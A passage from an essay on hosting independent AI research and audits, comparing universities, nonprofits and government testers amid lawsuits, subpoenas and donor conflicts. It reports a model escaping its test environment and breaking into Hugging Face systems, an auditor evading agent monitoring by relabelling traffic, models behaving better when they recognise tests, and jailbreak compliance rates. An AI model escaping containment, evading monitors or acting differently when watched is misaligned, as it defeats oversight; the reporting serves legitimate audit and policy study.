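An institute that doesn't depend on such a donor can still be sued. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, published reports saying that X let hate speech and false claims spread. X sued CCDH in July 2023, accusing it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X also said that CCDH had broken the site's terms of service by scraping, or collecting posts with automated tools.

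X did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to prove that anything in the reports was false. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute and three other civil liberties groups had argued to the court that companies should not be able to use a contract claim to collect damages for harm to their reputation, according to the institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

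X appealed. In their appeal brief, the same groups also opposed X's use of a federal anti-hacking law and defended scraping as vital to journalism and research, EFF explains. The judges heard the appeal in autumn 2026, more than three years after X sued. They seemed sceptical of X's case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the claim for damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information.

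The appeal matters for AI because developers also have terms of service, and testers often break them. Suppose the three researchers find that a model helps hackers, and a bank cancels a $10 million contract with its developer. Under X's theory, the developer could claim the $10 million because the tests broke its terms, even if the results were correct. The appeal court covers California, where several leading AI companies are based, so a ruling against X would make such a claim much harder to bring there.

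Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press and social media, has fared worse. In 2023 it reported that advertisements on X were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts. X said that the group had manipulated its feed to produce these pairings, and sued in Texas, Ireland and Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025) reports that the litigation went on for 15 months before Media Matters tried to bring the cases together in San Francisco. An appeal court decided that the group had waited too long and let the foreign lawsuits continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars.

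Media Matters campaigns openly against conservatives, so its reports deserve more checking than a neutral laboratory's. But suing in several countries would put pressure on a careful researcher too, because each case needs local lawyers and winning one doesn't end the others.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also burden a critic without suing it. On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man brought a subpoena from OpenAI to Tyler Johnston's home. Johnston was the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had helped produce a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI wanted evidence for its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional company.

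OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and said the company was trying to intimidate them. Several had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and one, Encode, had campaigned for SB 53, California's AI safety law.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether its critics had undisclosed ties to Musk or other competitors. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he points out that Encode had sided with Musk in the case, and says it is normal for a sheriff to deliver a subpoena. He also denies that OpenAI opposed SB 53. *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary, calls the Musk case a pretext.

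OpenAI had reason to ask some of these groups about Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case, and the Future of Life Institute, another recipient, had accepted $10 million from him in 2015. OpenAI had much less reason to ask the Midas Project. Johnston replied that it had never taken money from Musk and had criticised Musk's AI company even more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI, according to Futurism. He said he would have told OpenAI this if it had asked, so OpenAI could have emailed him first if it only wanted to know who funded his one-man nonprofit.

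Courts do limit such demands. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that ten days after the visit to Johnston's home, a judge temporarily stopped OpenAI from gathering more evidence about Musk's offer to buy it and any role Meta had played. But someone has to go to court and object. A university would pass the same subpoena to its lawyers, and most of its researchers would never see it. Johnston had to deal with his subpoena himself, and the Midas Project did no other work on the days he spent on it.

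The subpoena also affected his insurance. Johnston said some weeks later that brokers were refusing to cover the Midas Project because of news about the dispute. Sheffield Hallam's insurers had also withdrawn cover, but the university had a large income to draw on. A small nonprofit without insurance has to consider whether its next report could bankrupt it. The loss of insurance could deter Johnston even if OpenAI didn't intend it, and it cost the company nothing extra.

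### What a government can threaten

An institute that relies on foundation grants has no federal research money to lose. The Trump administration cut grants at Harvard, but it had nothing comparable to take from AI Now. This is probably independent institutes' greatest advantage over American universities, and they lose it if they accept government grants.

But a government can threaten an institute's tax exemption. American donors can deduct gifts to a registered charity from their taxable income, and foundations face much more paperwork if they fund an organisation that isn't one. In April 2025 President Trump said that Harvard should lose its tax exemption, and he also complained about the exemption of a nonprofit watchdog that had pursued him over ethics. In September, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, he ordered officials to make sure that no tax-exempt group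 was financing political violence. US law forbids a president to order an audit of a particular taxpayer, but a threat to a group's exemption can make donors nervous before any official acts on it.

Universities are charities too, so a researcher who leaves one for a nonprofit gains no protection here. A nonprofit's donors are also targets. In August 2025 Trump said the financier George Soros should face racketeering charges for supporting violent protests. Soros's Open Society Foundations denied supporting them. A prosecution would have threatened every group that relied on those foundations, including groups that officials did not know about.

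Regulators can also make demands of independent institutes. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Media Matters to hand over documents, saying it was investigating whether groups had illegally organised advertising boycotts. A judge blocked the order that August because she thought it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. By then, Media Matters was fighting both a company and the government over much the same work.

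The most personal threat has been deportation. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on Imran Ahmed, the British head of CCDH, and four other Europeans. It accused them of working to censor free speech or to burden American technology companies with unfair regulation. Ahmed is a permanent US resident living in Washington, and he says his wife and child are American citizens. He sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

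*US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026) reports that another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed Ahmed's lawsuit on 8 September 2026. She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them. She kept his protection in place for five more business days so he could appeal. CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) says he asked her to extend the protection. It also quotes her remark that the Secretary of State had acted "without a hint of irony" in making Ahmed deportable to protect free expression.

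Two months earlier, a federal judge had blocked the wider policy of denying visas to foreigners who study disinformation and hate speech, or deporting them. Ahmed's position was still uncertain because his case depended on which court could hear it. Universities trying to recover cancelled grants have faced the same problem.

Ahmed's work now covers AI. CCDH says it found early in 2026 that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that depicted children. A foreign researcher at a university could also face deportation for publishing the same finding, but the university would carry on, while CCDH could lose its chief executive and best-known spokesman. Many AI safety researchers in the United States are foreign, so an institute that employs them might sensibly avoid relying on one person to lead its most contentious work.

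### Depending on a few donors

Independent institutes depend on funders, and AI safety has relatively few. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from the couple. His estimate is rough and two years old, it excludes company and government spending, and his own charity had received some of the couple's money.

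GovAI, for example, thanked three funders when it relaunched, including Open Philanthropy. Bostrom's institute, which was part of Oxford, had depended on the same foundation. Its main funders before 2016 had given it about £4.4 million in total, and Open Philanthropy then gave £14.9 million in two grants. So joining a university doesn't by itself give a group more donors. Ough's history of the institute appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that Open Philanthropy also funds, as the article discloses.

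Having several donors can protect an institute from losing much of its money at once. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year. An institute with one donor has a 10% chance of losing all its money. With ten equal donors who decide independently, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing half or more of its money in a year is only about one in 600. If all ten take advice from the same few people, they may leave together, and the institute is hardly safer than with one donor.

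In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation stopped funding several subjects, including whether AI systems might be sentient. Moskovitz explained that controversial grants used up attention and goodwill as well as money. Any donor may drop a subject, but when one couple provides so much of a field's money, their decision can end a line of research at several institutes at once.

Donors worried about human extinction could produce the same selection that Holman and Bruner described with heart drugs, even without a company involved, by funding researchers who already share that worry. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued that this money draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The donors can reply that for years hardly anyone else would pay for research on catastrophic risks. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy itself published an appeal for more funders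 to enter the field. That same month ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and society, which should help groups with other priorities.

### Donors who own part of an AI company

Some of the largest donors also have a financial interest in the companies their grantees study. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives millions of dollars a year to AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

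Suppose a donor holds $500 million of shares in an AI company and gives an institute $500,000 a year. If the institute publishes a report that lowers the share price by 1%, the donor loses $5 million, ten times the annual grant. A donor who cares about safety may accept the loss or even welcome the report. But the institute's director can do the same calculation and may choose to investigate a different company first. This self-censorship could also make the donor's company look safer than its rivals because nobody had examined it as closely.

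The donors have a reasonable defence. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle so that he can't profit from them personally. Many of these donors also funded AI safety research before Anthropic existed, so they are unlikely to have taken up the subject to protect an investment. But moving the shares doesn't remove the conflict entirely, because if the shares fund future grants, a fall in Anthropic's value leaves less money for every institute hoping for one.

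The conflict is likely to grow. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Some of that money will probably go to AI safety groups, which would then depend on the success of a company they ought to be checking.

OpenAI's charity raises the same problem more directly. The OpenAI Foundation holds a stake in the company worth about $130 billion. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that all but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. Because the foundation isn't legally a private foundation, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. Some of the nonprofits that might apply for its grants are similar to those that received the subpoenas. OpenAI has promised $25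 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. That money could fund a lot of useful work, but the foundation would be a poor source of funding for a test of OpenAI's models.

AI Now refuses corporate money, but this doesn't rule out indirect ties to the companies, since a foundation's endowment may well include technology shares. Such a tie is much weaker than Moskovitz's or Tallinn's, because no single company matters much to a foundation that owns shares in hundreds. An institute that tests AI models will also often need access from the developer, whoever its donors are.

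### Willing to fight, but short of money

The hypothetical British university about to publish a report on face-recognition cameras faced an expected cost of £550,000, including £400,000 from the risk of losing overseas students. An independent institute has no students, so its expected cost for the same report would be only £150,000, from the risk of a lawsuit. A foreign state could still threaten its researchers' relatives or attack its computers, but could not use tuition fees to influence its managers.

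Giving way would also cost the institute more than it would cost a university, which would still have its students and its other research. Suppose the institute raises £2 million a year from donors who want it to expose surveillance companies, and most of them would leave if they learned that it had shelved a report. Even if the chance of their finding out were only 20%, giving way would have an expected cost of up to £400,000, compared with £150,000 for publishing. On these figures the institute should publish for financial reasons alone, so its director would not need to be braver than a university's finance director.

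An institute can't rely on average costs if it can't survive the worst case. If it has £1 million in reserve, a £3 million lawsuit will close it before it can recover the loss over the 19 times out of 20 when nobody sues. A company seeking damages gains little by bankrupting an institute, because it can't collect more than the institute owns, but a company that wants to silence the institute succeeds by closing it.

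A rich university can easily afford to lose such a case. A $2 million legal bill is about 0.004% of Harvard's endowment. Most universities are far poorer than Harvard, but even Sheffield Hallam could have paid for a long libel trial more easily than the Midas Project.

A university may have the money to support its researchers and still not spend it on them. Stanford paid for years of litigation but let its team's contracts lapse. An institute usually has the same goals as its researchers, so its lawyer is less likely to recommend dropping the work to protect something else. CCDH kept publishing while X's case against it went through the courts.

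Outside lawyers can make up part of the difference. Civil liberties groups supported CCDH without being parties to the case, and Breyer struck out some of X's claims under a California law that lets a defendant recover its legal costs if it defeats a lawsuit aimed at its speech. But such help is easiest to find for a famous case with an important principle at stake, and less likely for a subpoena that takes up two months of one man's time.

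## Which host suits AI auditing, and which suits policy work?

An institute's shortage of money matters much more for some kinds of AI research than for others. The three researchers who tested a model's refusals needed an account, some software and four months. They would have needed the developer's internal records, and probably a desk in its office, to find out whether its staff had seen the same failures and released the model anyway. Working out what the law should require of such a company would mostly have taken time to read and officials willing to talk.

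The first two tasks are AI audits, in which people from outside an AI developer assess the developer or one of its systems against stated criteria. The third is policy research. A host that does one of these tasks well may be poorly suited to another.

### Testing a public model from outside

University groups did a good deal of outside testing in 2025 and 2026. A University of Pennsylvania team held about 28,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, asking it to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted drug. The model complied about a third of the time, and 72% of the time when the researchers added persuasion techniques that work on people, such as citing an authority. At Stanford, researchers told therapy chatbots that they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. One chatbot replied with the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.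 Early in 2026, a group led from the University of Cambridge checked what the makers of 30 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had published about them. The group found no results from the makers' own safety tests for 25 of the agents. Stanford's transparency index also relies on public information.

Like *Gender Shades*, this work needed little computing power and did not require any company's consent or confidential information. A doctoral student can do it on an ordinary stipend, without signing a contract that gives the developer a say in what she publishes.

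Universities find it harder to work quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that a developer can change a model's filters or instructions overnight, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The Pennsylvania team published its results about a year after OpenAI released the model. Researchers can post a draft online without waiting for a journal, but few university groups have the staff to retest every new version.

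According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe a model may lose access to it or face legal threats, as in NYU's dispute with Facebook.

Outside testers also see only the finished product. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 model during training. The share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with customers. If the model later stops mentioning that it might be in a test, someone who tests only the released version will have no sign of the problem.

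### Auditing a developer from inside

In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI, spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its AI agents. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring ignored it, a flaw nobody could have discovered by chatting with Claude.

Brundage and colleagues sort inside audits into four levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing several versions of a system, read some internal documents and take most of what the company tells them on trust. Brundage and colleagues estimate that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit takes months, includes interviews with staff and costs $1 million or more. The top two levels would need continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. At the highest,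 auditors would be able to catch deliberate deception, which nobody can yet do, according to the paper. These prices are very rough guesses, and several of the paper's authors have an interest in the demand for such audits because they work for organisations that carry them out.

Few university grants would cover much of this. In November 2026 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) awarded seven teams $3.5 million, or about $500,000 each. A team could spend its whole grant on one audit at the lowest level. By contrast, METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

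Universities are also short of the right people. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) acknowledges that they lack the computing power, the data and the mix of researchers and software engineers needed to work on large models. It mentions reports that Meta offered leading researchers $100 million or more. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, has said that those companies' pay constrains its recruiting. A university that paid even one junior engineer on that scale would have to justify the salary to its professors.

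Developers worry about leaks as well. METR (2026) explains that it sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality and that its staff refer to unreleased models by codename. In 2026 attackers stole one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A university department is harder to secure because students and visitors come and go. Outsiders can also request researchers' emails at a public university, as they did at Washington, so a developer would want to know whether the law exempted its files.

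A university's commitment to publishing can be an obstacle too. Many universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto a paper, and a doctoral student can't build a thesis on results she isn't allowed to show anyone. Refusing such contracts protects academic freedom, but it rules a university out if the developer insists on approving the text. Academic timetables also fit poorly with those of developers, some of which demand results extremely quickly, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

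Some university researchers have gained access to companies to audit them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) discusses a Northeastern University team's audit of the hiring software company Pymetrics and an Oxford team's audit of the drug company AstraZeneca. The Northeastern team audited only one product because it couldn't get access to Pymetrics' other tools. AstraZeneca had bought some of its data and models from suppliers, which limited what both the company and the auditors could check.

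Universities are better placed to audit AI that they use themselves. About a third of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed dealt with healthcare, and a university with a teaching hospital can observe how a diagnostic system performs on its own patients. But the hospital can't see how the supplier trained the model, and a bad report would embarrass the people who bought the system.

### Independence comes in degrees

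An auditor can be a separate organisation and still depend on the developer, which may choose the auditor, pay it, decide what it sees and approve what it publishes. An accounting firm hired under a confidentiality agreement may depend on the developer in all four ways. The three university researchers depended on the company only for their account.

Dependence on client fees has caused the best-known audit failures. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors missed or overlooked huge frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors rely on a few large clients. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist auditor might have only five clients. If they paid equal fees, each would provide 20%, which is above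 both limits.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes scoring an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. One is who controls the auditor. The score is 0 if developers review their own work, 1 if a second team in the same chain of command reviews it, and 2 if the developer pays an outside organisation to do so. A score of 3 requires that someone other than the developer appoints and pays the auditor, and that the auditor has an enforceable right of access.

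A separate score covers shared technology, because auditors increasingly use AI to check AI. Suppose a developer's system and the auditor's each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 4% of faults. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both will miss 12%, and if they always fail together, both will miss 20%. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand auditors of the same kind are worth no more than two independent ones.

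The remaining score depends on who could have tampered with the evidence unnoticed. An AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0, and records that its provider controls get 1. Higher scores require technical protection against anyone faking the records or altering them later. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores, so even an institute that a regulator appoints and pays, and that uses unrelated software, would get 1 overall if it relied on logs the developer could have edited.

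Taking the lowest of the three scores as the grade is harsh, but it prevents a developer from advertising the auditor's independence while supplying all the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from a mathematical model with values they chose, so it doesn't describe how real audits perform. The grade doesn't cover whether the auditor asked sensible questions or who can edit or stop the report.

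Independent auditors seem uncommon in the research literature. Davis and colleagues, at two universities in Montreal, screened 4,259 documents and reviewed the 58 that covered how AI systems work with other software, people or organisations. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. The main reason seems to be that people inside a company already have the data and permissions an auditor needs.

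These are percentages of documents, and about two-thirds of the documents proposed a method without applying an existing one. The team ran its searches in November 2024, and under 30% of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or similar AI. The review is therefore weak evidence of how developers of the most advanced models treat outside auditors today, and the evaluators' own terms are a better guide.

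### How METR and Apollo get access

METR depends on AI companies less for money than for access. METR says it relies on donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies. It also cannot accept donations from employees of the leading developers, although an earlier fundraising post by its founder had allowed some. Its supporters include foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies, so a developer that took offence could raise its costs as well as cut off its access.

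METR's control over publication has improved. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and said that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small operation without human permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

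The agreements still gave the companies a lot of protection. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw without a public announcement until it approved its private information for publication. Companies could also remove private details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it thought the omission mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

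METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, and it was reasonable to leave out a claim it couldn't defend. A more serious problem is that a company could withdraw without readers being able to tell. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked what METR found, the results from the remaining four might make the industry look safer than it is.

Inside access has expanded unevenly since then. In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI but couldn't question the model involved. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI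 agents, which were often unreliable. If those agents ran on a model closely related to the one under investigation, they might also have had the same blind spots.

In October METR reported a longer joint exercise at OpenAI. One person from each organisation spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring, and they found several new weaknesses. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. By November, according to Kalkar and colleagues, there were already tensions over what such evaluators could publish.

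Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, has also worked by invitation. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the finished model, which it said behaved better, so readers learned of the unwelcome result from the company itself. OpenAI, which has also used Apollo, said in November 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors in money or credits, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. But an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

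### The test that OpenAI paid for

The case of Epoch AI, an independent institute that tracks progress in AI, shows why readers need to know such terms. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that it was the funder.

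In January 2025 Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. He apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the first 300 problems, and that Epoch was withholding the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI so that it could check the results.

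When OpenAI released o3 to the public that April, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%. This shows the value of having someone other than the developer run the test, though it doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had announced and had less computing power for each problem.

Under the graded protocol, Epoch AI's legal independence would have earned it at most a 2 for control, because the developer was paying. The more damaging mistake was signing a contract that kept readers from knowing who was paying. A university could make the same mistake, but a research office with a rule against secret sponsors would probably have rejected the contract.

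### Government institutes as a third kind of host

Governments have set up their own testing bodies, mainly Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They have some advantages that universities and nonprofits can't match. They can hire people with security clearances and handle information about weapons, they don't depend on donors, and developers would hesitate to sue them. Brundage and colleagues report that both bodies found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. Some developers also showed government testers internal documents and records of a model's reasoning, which most outside evaluators don't get.

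Yet the companies still decided whether to give outside testers access to their models when Brundage and colleagues surveyed such testing in December 2025. They also doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they prefer private auditors under public supervision. People who work for private auditors might be expected to prefer that, but governments do struggle to match AI companies' pay.

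A government body's independence also depends on its ministers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A university researcher who studies bias in hiring software may struggle to find funding, but a minister can't remove the subject from her job description.

National interest can affect even a sound test. In September 2025 CAISI reported that the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI could publish this more easily than a university could, because it had no Chinese students or Beijing office to worry about. But the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented the evaluation as evidence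 that American AI dominates. Outsiders can download DeepSeek's models and check the 94% figure, but they have more reason to be cautious about a government's choice of which models to compare.

### Laws that favour one kind of host

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act removes a company's power to decide who sees some of its data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which can vet her and require the company to provide data for studying serious risks to the public. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, keep the data secure and make her results freely available to the public.

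Universities meet the first condition automatically. An independent institute can also qualify if research is its main purpose, but a campaign group probably can't. A separate rule gives nonprofits access to data that is already public. The procedure for vetted researchers has been in use only since October 2025, and a company may ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Companies don't always comply. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

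The article is much less useful for auditing AI. It covers platforms and search engines, so it gives no general right to inspect an AI developer or an unreleased model. A researcher might be able to use it to get data on how images made by the chatbot Grok spread on X, because X is a large platform, but not to see how X's sister company trained Grok. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

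From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers of the most advanced AI to each year "retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with it. A university could in principle do these audits, but they would involve fixed deadlines, a lot of confidential material and possible liability for mistakes. A specialist institute or a commercial firm would be much better suited to the work. Anthropic has already partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business.

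The word "retain" suggests that the developer will choose and pay its auditor, in which case the audit could score at most 2 for control. A compliance audit is also narrower than adversarial research, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its published safety plan without assessing whether the plan was any good. Connecticut's new pilot scheme does better on one point, because the state will select up to five organisations to assess AI systems. California will be able to approve evaluators, but developers don't have to hire one.

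Kalkar and colleagues complain that such laws concentrate on catastrophic risks from the largest developers and neglect AI in ordinary use, such as software that screens job applicants. They too work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from a wider market. But if lawmakers did extend the laws to ordinary uses, universities would have more to offer, because they employ doctors, lawyers and teachers who understand the settings where people use these systems.

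### Policy research

Policy research needs much less from a developer than auditing does. Most of the material is public, the work takes little computing power, and people will do it for ordinary academic salaries. No company has to approve the result. Policy researchers rarely breach anyone's terms of service, but they can still face legal demands. Several of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed had argued with it about policy.

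The difficulty is finishing the research in time. Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and California all passed laws concerning outside evaluation of AI within about six months in 2026. The McGill and Montreal review was careful, and three people screened documents and discussed their disagreements, but it appeared in August 2026, 21 months after its searches. Charnock, then a fellow at GovAI, and colleagues published detailed advice on audits inside AI companies in September, a month after METR and Redwood visited OpenAI.

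This comparison is a little unfair, since reviewing thousands of documents takes longer than writing a proposal. Legislators need both. Universities are well suited to questions that take years to answer, such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm. A tenured law professor can spend five years on one and then publish an answer that every company and donor in the field dislikes. An institute that depends on a few donors may find that harder, though university energy centres may also have written what suited their funders.

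An institute that audits companies from inside has an extra reason to be careful about policy work. METR needs developers to keep giving it access, and has admitted that this affected some of its judgments. Its president still gave evidence to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident within weeks of the investigation. But a policy paper recommending heavy fines for OpenAI would be safer coming from people who don't need access to the company.

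Policy researchers often collaborate across hosts. Charnock's co-authors include people at Harvard and Stanford, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from seven universities as well as institutes and companies. Government bodies can help with practical questions. Virginia, for example, has asked a state commission to study whether independent evaluators would be feasible and useful. But such a body is unlikely to attack the policy of the government that employs it.

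| Task | University | Independent institute | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a public model | Good fit. Pennsylvania and Stanford teams needed only ordinary access, but results can date quickly. | Good fit if it discloses its funders, which Epoch AI at first did not. | Useful, especially for foreign models such as DeepSeek's, but national interest may affect the choice of test. |
| Auditing a developer from inside | Poor fit as leader, for lack of money, engineers and secrecy. Better for AI in use, for example in hospitals. | Best fit so far. METR has worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but only by invitation. | Strong on secrets and early access. Hiring is difficult, and ministers can narrow the subject. |
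| Policy research | Best for slow or unpopular questions. The Montreal review took 21 months. | Best for urgent questions, as GovAI's speed suggests. Inside auditors have a reason to be tactful. | Suits practical questions, such as Virginia's study, better than criticism of its own government. |

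## Which safeguards make a host more reliable?

Universities and independent institutes fail in different ways, so no single rule would make both reliable. A ban on donor control doesn't help an institute that can't afford a lawyer. That institute needs free legal help, which wouldn't protect a researcher whose university lets her contract run out. Most of the safeguards proposed for AI research come from medicine, journalism and computer security, where some have a track record.

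### Gift agreements that the faculty can read

Reformers want universities to publish their gift agreements (contracts with donors), let a faculty committee read them before anyone signs, and refuse any clause that gives the donor a say over appointments, topics or findings. Puleng LenkaBula, who heads the University of South Africa, wants research money to be "free of conditionalities" that stop researchers pursuing their questions, according to Times Higher Education's *Funders ‘must not determine universities’ mission’* (2026).

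Such rules would have applied to some real agreements. In 2018, after a long campaign by students, George Mason University in Virginia released old contracts that had given donors, including the Charles Koch Foundation, a say in choosing some professors. The university's president admitted that the contracts fell short of the academic independence he expected. The Koch Foundation then said it would publish its multi-year agreements with universities. But in 2019 Virginia's supreme court ruled that George Mason's separate fundraising foundation did not have to open its records, so a publication rule has to cover university fundraising foundations too.

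Donors can also invoke a clause many years after agreeing to it. In 2021 the historian Beverly Gage resigned as head of a Yale programme on statecraft after its donors pressed for an outside advisory board that Yale had promised them in a 2006 agreement. Yale's president apologised to her. A faculty committee could have removed the clause in 2006.

Gift rules are less effective when a donor puts nothing in writing. When New America parted with Barry Lynn's team, its president was hoping for more money from Google, and no contract can stop an institution from hoping for future donations. The usual rules also would not apply to a campus-wide chatbot licence, which is a purchase, or to computing credits from a company's research programme. To protect adversarial research on AI, a university would have to publish those contracts as well.

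### Disclosing ties to companies

Journals already require authors to declare competing interests, but many researchers don't. Meta's research blog listed more than 1,000 people who had received fellowships or open awards from the company, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. The gap doesn't show how many recipients hid their funding, because one figure counts people and the other counts papers. Still, if each recipient had published one paper alone and acknowledged the funding, there would be more than twice as many. Some authors named a company as their funder and then declared no competing interests.

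Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to prompt authors several times to disclose their ties, keep a shared database of those ties, remove reviewers who hide them and retract papers whose authors hide them. Mandatory retraction seems too harsh for an honest mistake, since a published correction would inform readers just as well. A company could also search its critics' histories, find a forgotten student fellowship and demand that the journal withdraw a sound paper.

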